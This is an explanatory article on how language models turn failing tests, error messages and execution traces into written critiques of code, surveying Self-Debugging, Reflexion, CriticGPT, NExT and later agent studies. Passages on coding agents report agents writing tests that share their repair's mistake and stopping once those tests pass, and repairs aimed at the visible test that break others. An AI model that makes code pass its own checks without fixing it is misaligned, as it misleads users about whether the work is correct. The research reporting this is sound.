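# Turning error messages and execution traces into natural-language critiques of code

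## What does a failing test tell us, and what must a critique add?

A critique of code is an explanation in words of what is wrong with it and why, often with a suggested change. Programmers write critiques for one another in code review, teachers write them for students, and language models now write them too. Models can work from the output of a failed test, which may include a wrong result, an error message or a record of the run. This output is easy to get, but it seldom contains the reason for the failure. Finding that reason has long been the work of debugging. It is now also a problem in AI training, because developers want large numbers of reliable critiques to train other models to find flaws in code.

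According to course slides from the University of Washington, a test shows that a problem exists, and debugging pinpoints its location and cause.

### A small function that fails

The following invented Python function should return the mean of the `k` highest scores in a list.

```python
def mean_of_top(scores, k):
    top = sorted(scores)[:k]
    return sum(top) / k
```

For the list `[1, 5, 9]` and `k = 2`, the two highest scores are 5 and 9, so the function should return their mean, 7.0. It returns 3.0. This is a failing test, an input with an expected result that the program does not produce. It shows that something is wrong for this input, but not which line is wrong, because several quite different mistakes would give 3.0.

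The mistake here is easy to find. Python's `sorted()` builds a new list in ascending order (Dalke and Hettinger, *Sorting Techniques*), and the slice `[:k]` keeps the first `k` items, so the function averages the lowest scores. Sorting in descending order with `sorted(scores, reverse=True)` would fix it.

An execution trace records which lines the computer executed during a run, in what order, and what values the variables took. The trace for this run is short.

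```
line 1   scores = [1, 5, 9], k = 2
line 2   top = [1, 5]
line 3   returns 3.0
```

Anyone who knows that `top` should hold 5 and 9 can see that the run goes wrong at line 2, but nothing in the trace marks that line as the error. `[1, 5]` is a valid list, and it is wrong only because of what the function is meant to do.

Programmers use the word "bug" for the mistake, for its effect inside the program and for the bad result. Ammann and Offutt, in *Why Do We Test Software?*, call these a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a static defect in the software, an error is the incorrect internal state that results from it, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside. In `mean_of_top`, the fault is the ascending sort on line 2, the error is the list `[1, 5]` in `top`, and the failure is the 3.0. Ammann and Offutt compare this to medicine, where the patient reports symptoms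 (failures) and the doctor looks for the ailment (the fault), checking for internal anomalies such as high blood pressure (errors) along the way. Zeller, in *How Failures Come to be*, calls the same chain defect, infection and failure, while Ko, in *Debugging*, uses "fault" for the wrong state and "defect" for the wrong code.

According to Johnson-Matthews in *Revisiting the RIPR Model*, a fault leads to an observed failure only if four conditions hold: the run reaches the faulty code, the program's state becomes incorrect, the incorrect state carries through to the output or final state, and the tester looks at the part that is wrong. `mean_of_top([1, 5, 9], 3)` still returns the correct 5.0 because the three lowest scores are also the three highest. In an example from Ammann and Offutt, the third condition can fail. A function that should count the zeros in a list starts from the second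 element. On `[2, 7, 0]`, it starts in the wrong state but still returns the right count, 1. On `[0, 2, 7]`, it returns 0 instead of 1.

So a passing test is weak evidence that the code is sound, but a failing test is strong evidence of a fault if the expected result is right. That condition can matter in practice. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with 26,443 competitive programming problems and kept 18,820, partly because some test cases were malformed.

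### A crash that stops far from its cause

A program can also fail by stopping altogether. Suppose the scores come from a text file with one score per line, and a function called `read_scores` parses the file. The file contains a blank line, which the parser turns into `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". The list is now `[1, 5, None, 9]`, and the call to `mean_of_top` ends like this:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
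  File "report.py", line 5, in <module>
    print(mean_of_top(scores, 2))
  File "stats.py", line 2, in mean_of_top
    top = sorted(scores)[:k]
TypeError: '<' not supported between instances of 'NoneType' and 'int'
```

This is a traceback, the report that Python prints when a program crashes. It gives the error type, a message, and the chain of calls that led to the line where the program stopped. According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, the last line indicates what happened and the part before it shows the context. The message here is the usual one for sorting a list of mixed types. Real Python's *How to Use sorted() and sort() in Python* has a near-identical example, in which Python fails to compare `None` and 0 with the less-than operator.

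The traceback is accurate, but it omits the parser because it lists only the calls that were unfinished at the moment of the crash, and `read_scores` had already returned. A programmer who trusted the last entry would edit the sort, perhaps to skip any `None`. That would stop the crash, but the parser would still put `None` into lists that other functions use. The Python documentation's *traceback* page describes an option, `capture_locals`, that adds the local variables of each call to the report. This would show the `None` inside `scores`, but not the blank line that produced it. An execution trace of the whole program would include the step at which the parser created the `None`, but the programmer would have to find it among all the other steps.

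Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, works through a similar case, in which a small program should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. Zeller halts the program at the entrance to the sorting function, the obvious place to look for the bug, and finds that the list already has a third element, a zero, and that the stated size is 3. The fault is in the call, which passes a count that is one too large. Ko describes the general strategy as working backwards from the bad output to the line that produced it, then to the lines that supplied that line's data, and so on.

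The crash also hides the earlier failure. Once someone fixes the parser to skip blank lines, `mean_of_top` receives `[1, 5, 9]` and returns 3.0 with no error message. Zeller warns more generally that although a change that removes a failure establishes its cause, the program may still contain other defects.

### Four critiques of one failure

Suppose four reviewers look at the first failure, the 3.0 in place of 7.0, and each writes a critique.

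| Kind of critique | What the reviewer writes | Result on `([1, 5, 9], 2)` after the suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the symptom | "The function returns 3.0 but should return 7.0. The calculation of the mean is incorrect and needs fixing." | No definite change to make |
| Names the true cause | "Line 2 sorts in ascending order, so `[:k]` keeps the lowest scores, 1 and 5, whose mean is 3.0. Sort with `reverse=True`." | 7.0 |
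| Names a wrong cause | "The slice on line 2 is off by one and leaves out the 9. Use `[:k+1]`." | 7.5 |
| Names a real flaw that did not cause this failure | "Line 3 divides by `k` even when the list has fewer than `k` items, so the mean comes out too low. Divide by `len(top)`." | 3.0 |

The symptom critique is true but adds nothing to the test result. The wrong-cause critique is more dangerous because it is convincing. It has the right line, a correct observation (the 9 is missing) and a specific change. Only the reason is wrong, since the slice holds two items, as it should.

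The critique about division makes a true claim, since `mean_of_top([8], 2)` returns 4.0 and most readers would expect 8.0. Whether that is a fault depends on what the function should do with short lists. As Ko points out, a defect is only as definite as the requirements. Even if it is a fault, it did not cause the 3.0, because in the failing test the list has three items, `top` has two, and dividing by 2 is correct. A reviewer asked to list every flaw in the function should mention the division, but a judge who asked only whether the critique was true would accept it even though it does not explain the failure.

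A good critique of a failure, then, has four parts.

- **Place:** where the fault is. For the 3.0 this is line 2, and for the crash it is the parser.
- **Cause:** what is wrong there, measured against what the code should do.
- **Link:** how the cause leads to the failure that someone observed. The ascending sort puts 1 and 5 in `top`, their sum is 6, and half of 6 is 3.0.
- **Change:** what to alter so that the failure disappears.

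The division critique fails on its link, which a reader can compare with an execution trace value by value. The change gives a second way to test a critique. Zeller reserves the word "diagnosis" for a theory that explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and also predicts new ones, such as the failure disappearing after a fix. Researchers can test that prediction with a repair check, in which they give the critique to a fixer, a model that rewrites the code after reading it, and run the tests again. A change can pass the tests and still be wrong. Replacing line 2 with `top = sorted(scores)[1:]` gives 7.0 on the failing test, but it gives 12.0 on `([1, 5, 9, 10], 2)`, which is too high because no score is above 10. This change is a plausible patch, one that passes the available tests, but not a correct patch, one that makes the program do what it was meant to do.

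Published definitions come close to these four parts. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) require a failure explanation to go beyond symptoms by linking the observed failure to the program elements and conditions behind it and identifying what must change. They score explanations on six yes-or-no criteria. Correct identification of the problem, a coherent causal chain and concrete next steps correspond to cause, link and change. The grounding criterion, which counts references to particular lines or functions, is a rough proxy for place. The other two, readability and brevity, concern presentation.

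Xie and colleagues divide a critique differently, into an analysis of the solution's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict on whether the code is correct. The verdict is redundant when a test has failed, but it matters when the critic (the model that writes the critique) has no test results.

A model can fix code better if it first writes a critique based on the test output than if it works from the raw output alone. Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, was 7.88% for the model's first attempts. It rose to 8.97% when the model revised them using the raw execution output, and to 11.76% when the model wrote a critique based on that output before revising. Revising from the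 raw output also broke some correct solutions, amounting to 1.33% of the total, while revising from the critiques broke none. The critiques added only the model's own reasoning about the output. These numbers are small and the model is weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to stronger models.

### Why critiques are wanted as labels

A critique label is a critique that developers treat as a correct answer when they train or score a critic. Good labels are expensive to produce. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) hired contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code that ChatGPT had written, and each critique took them around fifty minutes.

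That OpenAI project produced a critic called CriticGPT, and most of its training data came from planted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle mistakes, then described each mistake as if they had caught it in code review. They also tested each mistake on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three tries. Raters then compared critiques of the altered code, judging among other things whether a critique caught the known bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. By these criteria, the division critique above would count as missing the known bug, but not as inventing a problem. The off-by-one critique would count as an invented problem.

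Planting bugs meant that raters knew of a specific bug in the code, and raters who did agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations. The method worked well for its time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, rather than planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

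The drawback is that the bugs people plant differ considerably from the errors models make naturally, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge. They found the planted bugs more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Because of this difference, before the researchers added a search procedure that lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They also evaluated it on natural errors, but only ones that a human rater had already noticed, which tilts that set towards easy errors.

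Failing tests expose natural errors, the mistakes a model makes by itself, whether or not a person would have noticed them. McAleese and colleagues saw some evidence of this in a side experiment on hard competition problems. They paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed and asked contractors to pick the passing one. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly, because the critic, like the contractors, could not find the bugs behind the test failures.

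Tests can provide labels only for code that has them, whereas McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended work with no such answer key. A failing test also proves only that something is wrong, provided the test itself is sound, and doesn't describe the fault. A contractor who deliberately inserted the ascending sort in `mean_of_top` would have written down what the bug was. When a model makes the same mistake, the test shows only that the function returned 3.0 instead of 7.0, and a person or another model has to work out what the fault is.

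## How does a model turn a failing test into an explanation?

The simplest approach is to show the failing test to the model that wrote the code and ask it what went wrong. Two methods from 2023, Self-Debugging and Reflexion, made this a common step in code generation. Both used models far weaker than those of late 2026, but later systems still use much the same process.

### The Self-Debugging loop

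In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) used existing models without further training. They put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt and then ran the model in a loop.

1. The model writes a program from the problem description.
2. The computer runs the program on the available tests.
3. The model explains its program in words. Some versions skip this step.
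4. The model receives a feedback message with a verdict on the program and, depending on the version, the test result and the explanation.
5. The model rewrites the program, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. The loop stops when the verdict is "correct", or after ten rounds. Most successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

When the model has all the tests, their results determine whether the program is correct. This was the case on TransCoder, a set of 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, with ten tests each. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model saw only one of three tests, so it still had to judge whether a program that passed that test was correct. On Spider, a set of database questions, it had no tests and had to judge every program without them.

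Chen, Lin and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback message. For the faulty `mean_of_top`, which returns 3.0 instead of 7.0, the messages might look like this (the wording is invented).

| Format | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The code above is wrong. Please fix it." |
| Test result | The verdict, plus: "`mean_of_top([1, 5, 9], 2)` returned 3.0, expected 7.0." |
| Code explanation | The test result, plus: "The function sorts the scores in ascending order, takes the first `k` and divides their sum by `k`." |
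| Line-by-line trace | The test result, plus: "`sorted(scores)` gives `[1, 5, 9]`, the slice keeps `[1, 5]`, and 6 / 2 is 3.0." |

The model infers the trace from the code, without access to the values the variables took, so the trace may not match the actual run. If the model wrongly treated `sorted()` as putting the largest item first, it would write that `top` holds 9 and 5 and that the function returns 7.0. The trace would then repeat the mistake that caused the bug. NExT, a later method, uses traces recorded from real runs.

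The code explanation in the table correctly describes what the function does, but it is not yet a critique either, because it doesn't compare that behaviour with what the function should do. Chen, Lin and colleagues modelled this format on rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer explains code line by line to a rubber duck and notices the mistake along the way.

In one example, the model turns its description of a query into a critique by comparing it with the task. The model has to write a database query that lists the customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. Its first query joins the two conditions with OR. The model explains that this returns customers with either status, notes that the question asks for both, and concludes that the query is wrong. Its second query joins the conditions with AND and returns an empty table. The model explains the empty result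 by writing that the two conditions are mutually exclusive. The third query, which is correct, finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those in both groups.

### What the words add to the test result

The experiments let readers separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Codex was an early OpenAI model for code, and StarCoder is an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

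| Benchmark and model | No debugging | Verdict only | Test result | Test result and explanation | Test result and imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| MBPP, StarCoder | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
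| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| TransCoder, StarCoder | 70.0 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 73.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the tests. On the 500 MBPP problems in this experiment, adding the explanation to the test result helped Codex solve two more problems and GPT-3.5 ten more, but GPT-4 solved one fewer and StarCoder's total didn't change. On TransCoder, the largest gain was nine problems, for GPT-4. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The imagined trace lowered the scores of three of the four models on TransCoder, including a drop of 3.7 points for Codex.

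One reason may be that the bugs were easy. On both benchmarks, 60% to 70% of the successful repairs corrected a wrong output in a nearly correct program. For such programs, the expected and actual outputs may be enough information for the model.

Explanations and imagined execution traces helped Codex more when it had no test results. In a separate experiment on MBPP, Chen, Lin and colleagues had models judge their own programs without running the code. When Codex gave only a verdict, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, so its revisions broke more programs than they repaired. Its accuracy rose to 64.4% with an explanation and 66.2% with an imagined trace. GPT-4 reached 76.0% with or without the explanation.

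Chen, Lin and colleagues also had the model write messages about semantic errors (errors in what its code does), which are closer to a critique. In their preliminary results, these messages brought no benefit beyond the line-by-line explanation. Xie and colleagues later tested harder competition problems and measured a clearer gain from critiques over raw test output.

### Reflexion: keeping the explanation for the next attempt

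In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) asked the model for a critique directly. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The reflection goes into a memory that the model reads before trying again. In the programming experiments, the memory held one reflection at a time, and the model also saw its previous program and the test results.

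With this method, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Shinn and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested the rest on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
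| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not tell when its program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. When it had test results but no reflections, it did no better than its first attempt. This is the best early evidence that the written reflections themselves help, but the 8-point difference is only four problems. It also fits poorly with the Self-Debugging results, in which the same model gained 8 points on MBPP and 11 on TransCoder from test results alone. Shinn and colleagues suggest that retrying without reflection fails on harder tasks such as complex Rust programs.

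A reflection can be useful even if its diagnosis is wrong. In one example, set in a simulated household, the model has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp there, but the lamp is on desk 1. In its reflection, the model concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt it again takes the mug first, then switches on the lamp at desk 1 and succeeds. The note about the lamp's location helped, even though the search order hadn't caused the failure.

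A model can also keep repeating an unhelpful diagnosis. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes four HumanEval problems on which a Reflexion agent wrote nearly the same reflection over nine attempts. In one of them, the program searches for a zero of a function and never finishes. Each time, the model wrote that the code failed to update the two bounds of the search, but it never identified the input that triggered the endless loop or why the bounds failed to converge. Because such a reflection doesn't connect the supposed cause to the failing test, it gives the model no sign that the diagnosis may be wrong.

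### When the model also writes the tests

In Reflexion, the model writes its own tests from the problem description because HumanEval's tests are for scoring. Reflexion runs each attempt against up to six of these self-written tests to check whether it fails. If the expected result in one of them is wrong, a correct program fails, and the model has to explain a fault that does not exist.

The corrected `mean_of_top` sorts in descending order and returns 7.0 for `([1, 5, 9], 2)`. If a model writes a test with 7.5 as the expected result, the function fails it. The mistaken critique from earlier, that the slice is off by one and should be `[:k+1]`, fully accounts for this failure, and the change it suggests makes the test pass.

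GPT-4's own tests often failed correct programs. Shinn and colleagues report that when a program failed these tests, it was actually correct 59% of the time on MBPP's Python problems and 40% of the time on HumanEval. Of the programs that passed, 16% were wrong on MBPP and 1% on HumanEval. They link these undetected errors to Reflexion's poor result on MBPP in Python, where it solved 77.1% of the problems while GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. They considered false alarms the lesser problem, because the model might realise while reflecting that the test was wrong and leave its program alone.

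Later results give little support to that hope. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each problem. GPT-4o gave the right expected output in 90% of its HumanEval tests, but all ten tests were right for only 59% of the problems. When it wrote twenty tests per problem, that share fell to 48%.

They then let each model debug its programs for two rounds, using either the benchmark's tests or tests the model wrote itself. The model received either only a pass-or-fail verdict or the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. These are the percentages of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval that scores programs with many more tests.

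| Model | First attempt | Benchmark tests, verdict | Benchmark tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

All four models did better with details of the failure than with only a pass-or-fail verdict when the tests were right, but worse when they had written the tests themselves. A model given a wrong expected output tries to explain it and changes the program to match. In one HumanEval problem, GPT-4o's program was correct, but its test had 1 as the expected result instead of 4. GPT-4o abandoned its correct reading of the problem and broke the program.

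Chen, Tao and colleagues call this post-execution feedback, because it uses the result of the finished run. Their alternative, in-execution feedback, gives the model a test input and the recorded values of the variables before and after each block of code, but not the expected output or whether the program passed. With in-execution feedback, GPT-4o left the example's correct program unchanged. Its final score on HumanEval+ was 88.4%, slightly above its first attempt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 87.2%, slightly below its first attempt.

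The paper concludes that in-execution feedback, which gives the model values recorded while the program runs, is consistently better than pass/fail results, but its figures include an exception. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 47.6% with recorded values and to 49.1% with only pass/fail results from tests it wrote itself. Models write more wrong programs for hard problems, so a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug.

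### Tests written by coding agents

An agent that repairs real software faces the same difficulty, since bug reports rarely come with a test. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExecCritic* that an agent that writes both the repair and the test can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a function fails only on an empty list and the agent overlooks this. It may write a repair that doesn't handle the empty list, test it only on lists with items, see the test pass and stop.

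In one study, two agents split testing and repair. The first wrote a test from the bug report without seeing any attempted repair, and the second repaired the code but could not change the test. The test had to fail on the unrepaired code. A test with a wrong expected result can also fail there, so quality was measured by whether the test passed with the official fix in place. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, produced a test that met both conditions for 22.2% of the bug reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 87.8%.

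Whether the tests helped depended on their quality. The figures below show the share of issues that a Qwen repair agent resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

| Source of the tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 57.3% |
| Qwen, after training to write tests | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| The benchmark itself | 69.4% |

Despite its name, ExecCritic contains no written critique. The repair agent reads the test output directly, so bad tests did harm without any model describing the failure in words. The problem seems to shrink as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it repaired code using its own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, its own tests added only 0.7 points, while the benchmark's tests added 11.8.

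Poor tests can still help. In *REAgent* (2026), another system for resolving software issues, tests improved the results even though their average correctness ranged from only 23% to 46%. The effect probably depends on how much a system relies on a failing test. ExecCritic stops at the first repair that passes the test.

Many agents also use test files to print values, in effect recording small traces for themselves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by six models that were leading in late 2025. The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. Writing test files was not essential to success, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% of the issues and resolved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and resolved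 71.8%. Prompting four of the models to write more or fewer new test files changed the number of resolved issues by at most 13 out of 500 per model, with no statistically significant difference.

### Does written reflection still help?

Newer models still produce failures that need explaining. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared seven models and found that most of their failed programs ran without crashing but gave a wrong result, like the 3.0 from `mean_of_top`. These failures were also the hardest to repair.

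A second attempt can succeed by luck, so a fair test of written reflection compares it with a plain retry. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with small Qwen models on MBPP+, allowing up to eight retries after each failure. In a plain retry, the model saw only the original problem. In the other conditions, it saw its failed program with a notice that the program was wrong, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before retrying.

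| Model size | Plain retry | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of problems at its first attempt. Retrying with the test output added 12 points, while a plain retry added 18. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Models that were shown their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Writing a diagnosis reduced anchoring but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as plain retries at the largest and smallest model sizes. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small models, also gives anchoring as a plausible explanation, and adds that a model's new critique of its own code does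 not by itself refute that code.

The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, so it may not apply to stronger models. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 75 real bugs from Python projects. An agent based on gpt-5.4-mini failed 181 times, and the researchers retried each failure in several ways. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures, and a retry with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%. Retries fixed 37.2% when the model first turned the same transcript into a written lesson with the suspected files and functions, the root cause, what had failed and what to do next.

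Neither gain over a plain retry was statistically significant. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript it summarised, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better. With the larger gpt-5.4 it did 3.5 points worse, with a wider interval. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but the lesson also required an extra model call. Both models were behind the frontier by late 2026, and the smaller one ran at low reasoning effort, so a stronger model might write better lessons.

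The lessons listed a file that the official fix changed in 92.8% of the failures, while the source files in the final traceback included one in only 22.7%. But when the failed attempt had edited any code, the agent had already found the right file 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the lessons, so it usually knew where to look but still could not fix the bug.

The lesson's one possible advantage was that repairs made with it failed other tests less often. Ye and colleagues ran the successful repairs by gpt-5.4-mini against each project's full set of tests. Of the repairs made with the transcript, 11 of 71 failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 made with the lesson. An agent that sees the raw test output may aim its repair at that test, whereas a summary in words leaves out much of the detail. Ye and colleagues added this check after seeing the main results,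 and the counts are small.

Asking a current agent to reflect may be redundant if it already does so. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a coding agent completed 106 of 110 engineering simulation tasks whether or not the prompt told it to reflect on its files before running them. With only four failures left, the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of failed agent runs by replaying the runs. Extra reasoning made little difference to the recent model GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 40.6 with an average of 283 reasoning tokens and 45.2 with 3,385, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal for Claude Haiku 5.5.

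In most of these experiments, a model reads its own explanation, which contains little that it could not have worked out again. The effect can be larger when a different model reads the explanation. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) includes a small demonstration with Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. A DeepSeek model tried to repair faulty proofs using explanations from a Qwen model. It succeeded 4% of the time with explanations from the original Qwen and 29% of the time after Qwen was trained on proof errors and their explanations.

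## Which evidence leads to better explanations: the error message, the test, the code or the execution trace?

A model that explains a failure can use the program, the failing test, the error message, a trace of the run, or a combination of these. Porbeck and colleagues compared 93 combinations and found that, for two of the three models, the code and the test improved explanations the most, while documentation often made them worse. Execution traces have helped some models with some kinds of fault, but other experiments found no benefit, and strong models can now find nearly all faults in short programs by reading the code. Most experiments with traces count repaired programs without checking the explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations.

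### What each kind of evidence can reveal

A crash usually gives a model more information than a wrong result does. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) points out that Python itself detects a crash, usually close to the fault. (The crash caused by the blank line in the scores file was not close to its fault.) A wrong result is detected only when a test compares it with the expected value. The traceback then names the line of the test that made the comparison, wherever the fault is.

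Adnan and Kuhn measure the difference in bits. Suppose that the fault is on one of 32 lines, all equally likely. Finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, because each bit can halve the number of candidates. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass-or-fail verdict, y the returned value and τ the full trace. Then

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I(L; b) is the mutual information between L and b, the number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about L on average. The order holds because the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict. A verdict has only two possible values, so it can provide at most one bit. For `mean_of_top`, the verdict is "wrong", the returned value is 3.0, and the trace adds that `top` held `[1, 5]`.

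The inequality limits what a perfect reader could learn. A language model may learn less from a long trace than from a short message if it loses the relevant step among the others. But without a trace, the model has to work out the values itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. Older models did worse. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write out the traces of 38 failing runs of student programs, and it got 26% of them exactly right.

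### Shortening the trace

A raw trace grows with the length of the run. A three-line loop that runs a thousand times produces thousands of entries, and if each entry lists every variable, most of the text repeats unchanged values. Haque and colleagues found traces with more than 10,000 entries even in collections of short programs, and had to cut off almost 10% of the trace prompts for one collection.

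*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shorter format that adds the trace to the program as comments. The format has four main rules.

- The comment beside a line gives only the variables that the line changed.
- Each entry has a number that gives its place in the run.
- If a line ran more than three times, the comment keeps the first two entries and the last.
- A line that ran without changing any variable gets the note `NO_CHANGE`, which distinguishes it from a line that never ran.

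In this format, the failing run of `mean_of_top` looks like this:

```python
def mean_of_top(scores, k):     # (0) scores=[1, 5, 9]; k=2;
    top = sorted(scores)[:k]    # (1) top=[1, 5];
    return sum(top) / k         # (2) __return__=3.0;
```

The function has no loop, so nothing is left out. A version that adds up the scores one at a time, with the same fault and a longer list, shows how the format shortens a loop:

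```python
def mean_of_top(scores, k):        # (0) scores=[1, 5, 7, 8, 9]; k=4;
    total = 0                      # (1) total=0;
    for s in sorted(scores)[:k]:   # (2) s=1; (4) s=5; ...; (8) s=8;
        total += s                 # (3) total=1; (5) total=6; ...; (9) total=21;
    return total / k               # (10) __return__=5.25;
```

The loop starts at 1 and ends at 8, so a reader can see that it includes the lowest score and never reaches the 9. If something had gone wrong only in the third pass, the format would have hidden that step.

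In the shorter format, 95% of the repair problems that Ni and colleagues used fit into 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with traces of all three tests included. Only 60% fit in an older format that writes out every executed line with its variables. The shorter format still prints long lists in full, and it doesn't record whether the condition of an `if` statement was true, although the numbering shows which branch ran.

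### Training a model to explain traces

Ni and colleagues wanted PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, to read these traces, explain the bug in words and then write a corrected program. They call the explanation a rationale, but it is in effect a critique.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model explained the errors correctly in only about 30% of the sampled explanations, and some cited exceptions that did not appear in the trace. The traces still helped with repair. Across six models that had to explain the error before repairing the code, removing the trace lowered the average repair rate from 31.3% to 26.5% on one set of problems and from 48.4% to 44.1% on another. On the second set, the rate was higher (56.2%) when the models had the trace and repaired the code without explaining first.

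For training, Ni and colleagues collected 10,047 faulty programs that models had written for MBPP problems. They then ran the following loop.

1. Select the training problems that the original model repairs in at most 10% of its attempts.
2. Have the model write 32 explanations for each problem (96 in the first round), each with a repaired program.
3. Run the tests and discard every explanation whose program fails.
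4. Train the original model on the remaining explanations and programs, using at most three per problem.
5. Return to step 2 with the newly trained model.

After ten rounds, they kept the version that repaired the most programs in a separate set of 1,468. Nobody labelled the explanations by hand. The tests in step 3 check only the program, so a wrong explanation with a working repair stays in the training data.

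The repair rate depends on both the quality of the explanation and how well the model programs. To judge the explanations separately, Ni and colleagues had two smaller PaLM 2 models attempt the repairs using those explanations. They reasoned that a weaker model would depend more on the explanation and that errors in the explanation would harm its repairs more. The table gives single-attempt repair rates on the 1,468 programs, with results for the two smaller models averaged.

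| Model that wrote the explanation | Its own repairs | Repairs by the smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L before training | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| PaLM 2-L after training | 49.3% | 28.8% |
| PaLM 2-L before training, no traces | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| PaLM 2-L after training, no traces | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 44.8% |

After training, the version with traces scored about five points higher than the version without them on both measures. The difference in the explanations was clearer on HumanEvalFix-Plus, a set of 164 faulty programs from outside the training data. Training with traces raised the smaller models' repair rate on this set from 31.9% to 38.0%, while training without traces barely changed it, from 30.4% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that recorded values can improve the explanations themselves, at least for a model of that generation.

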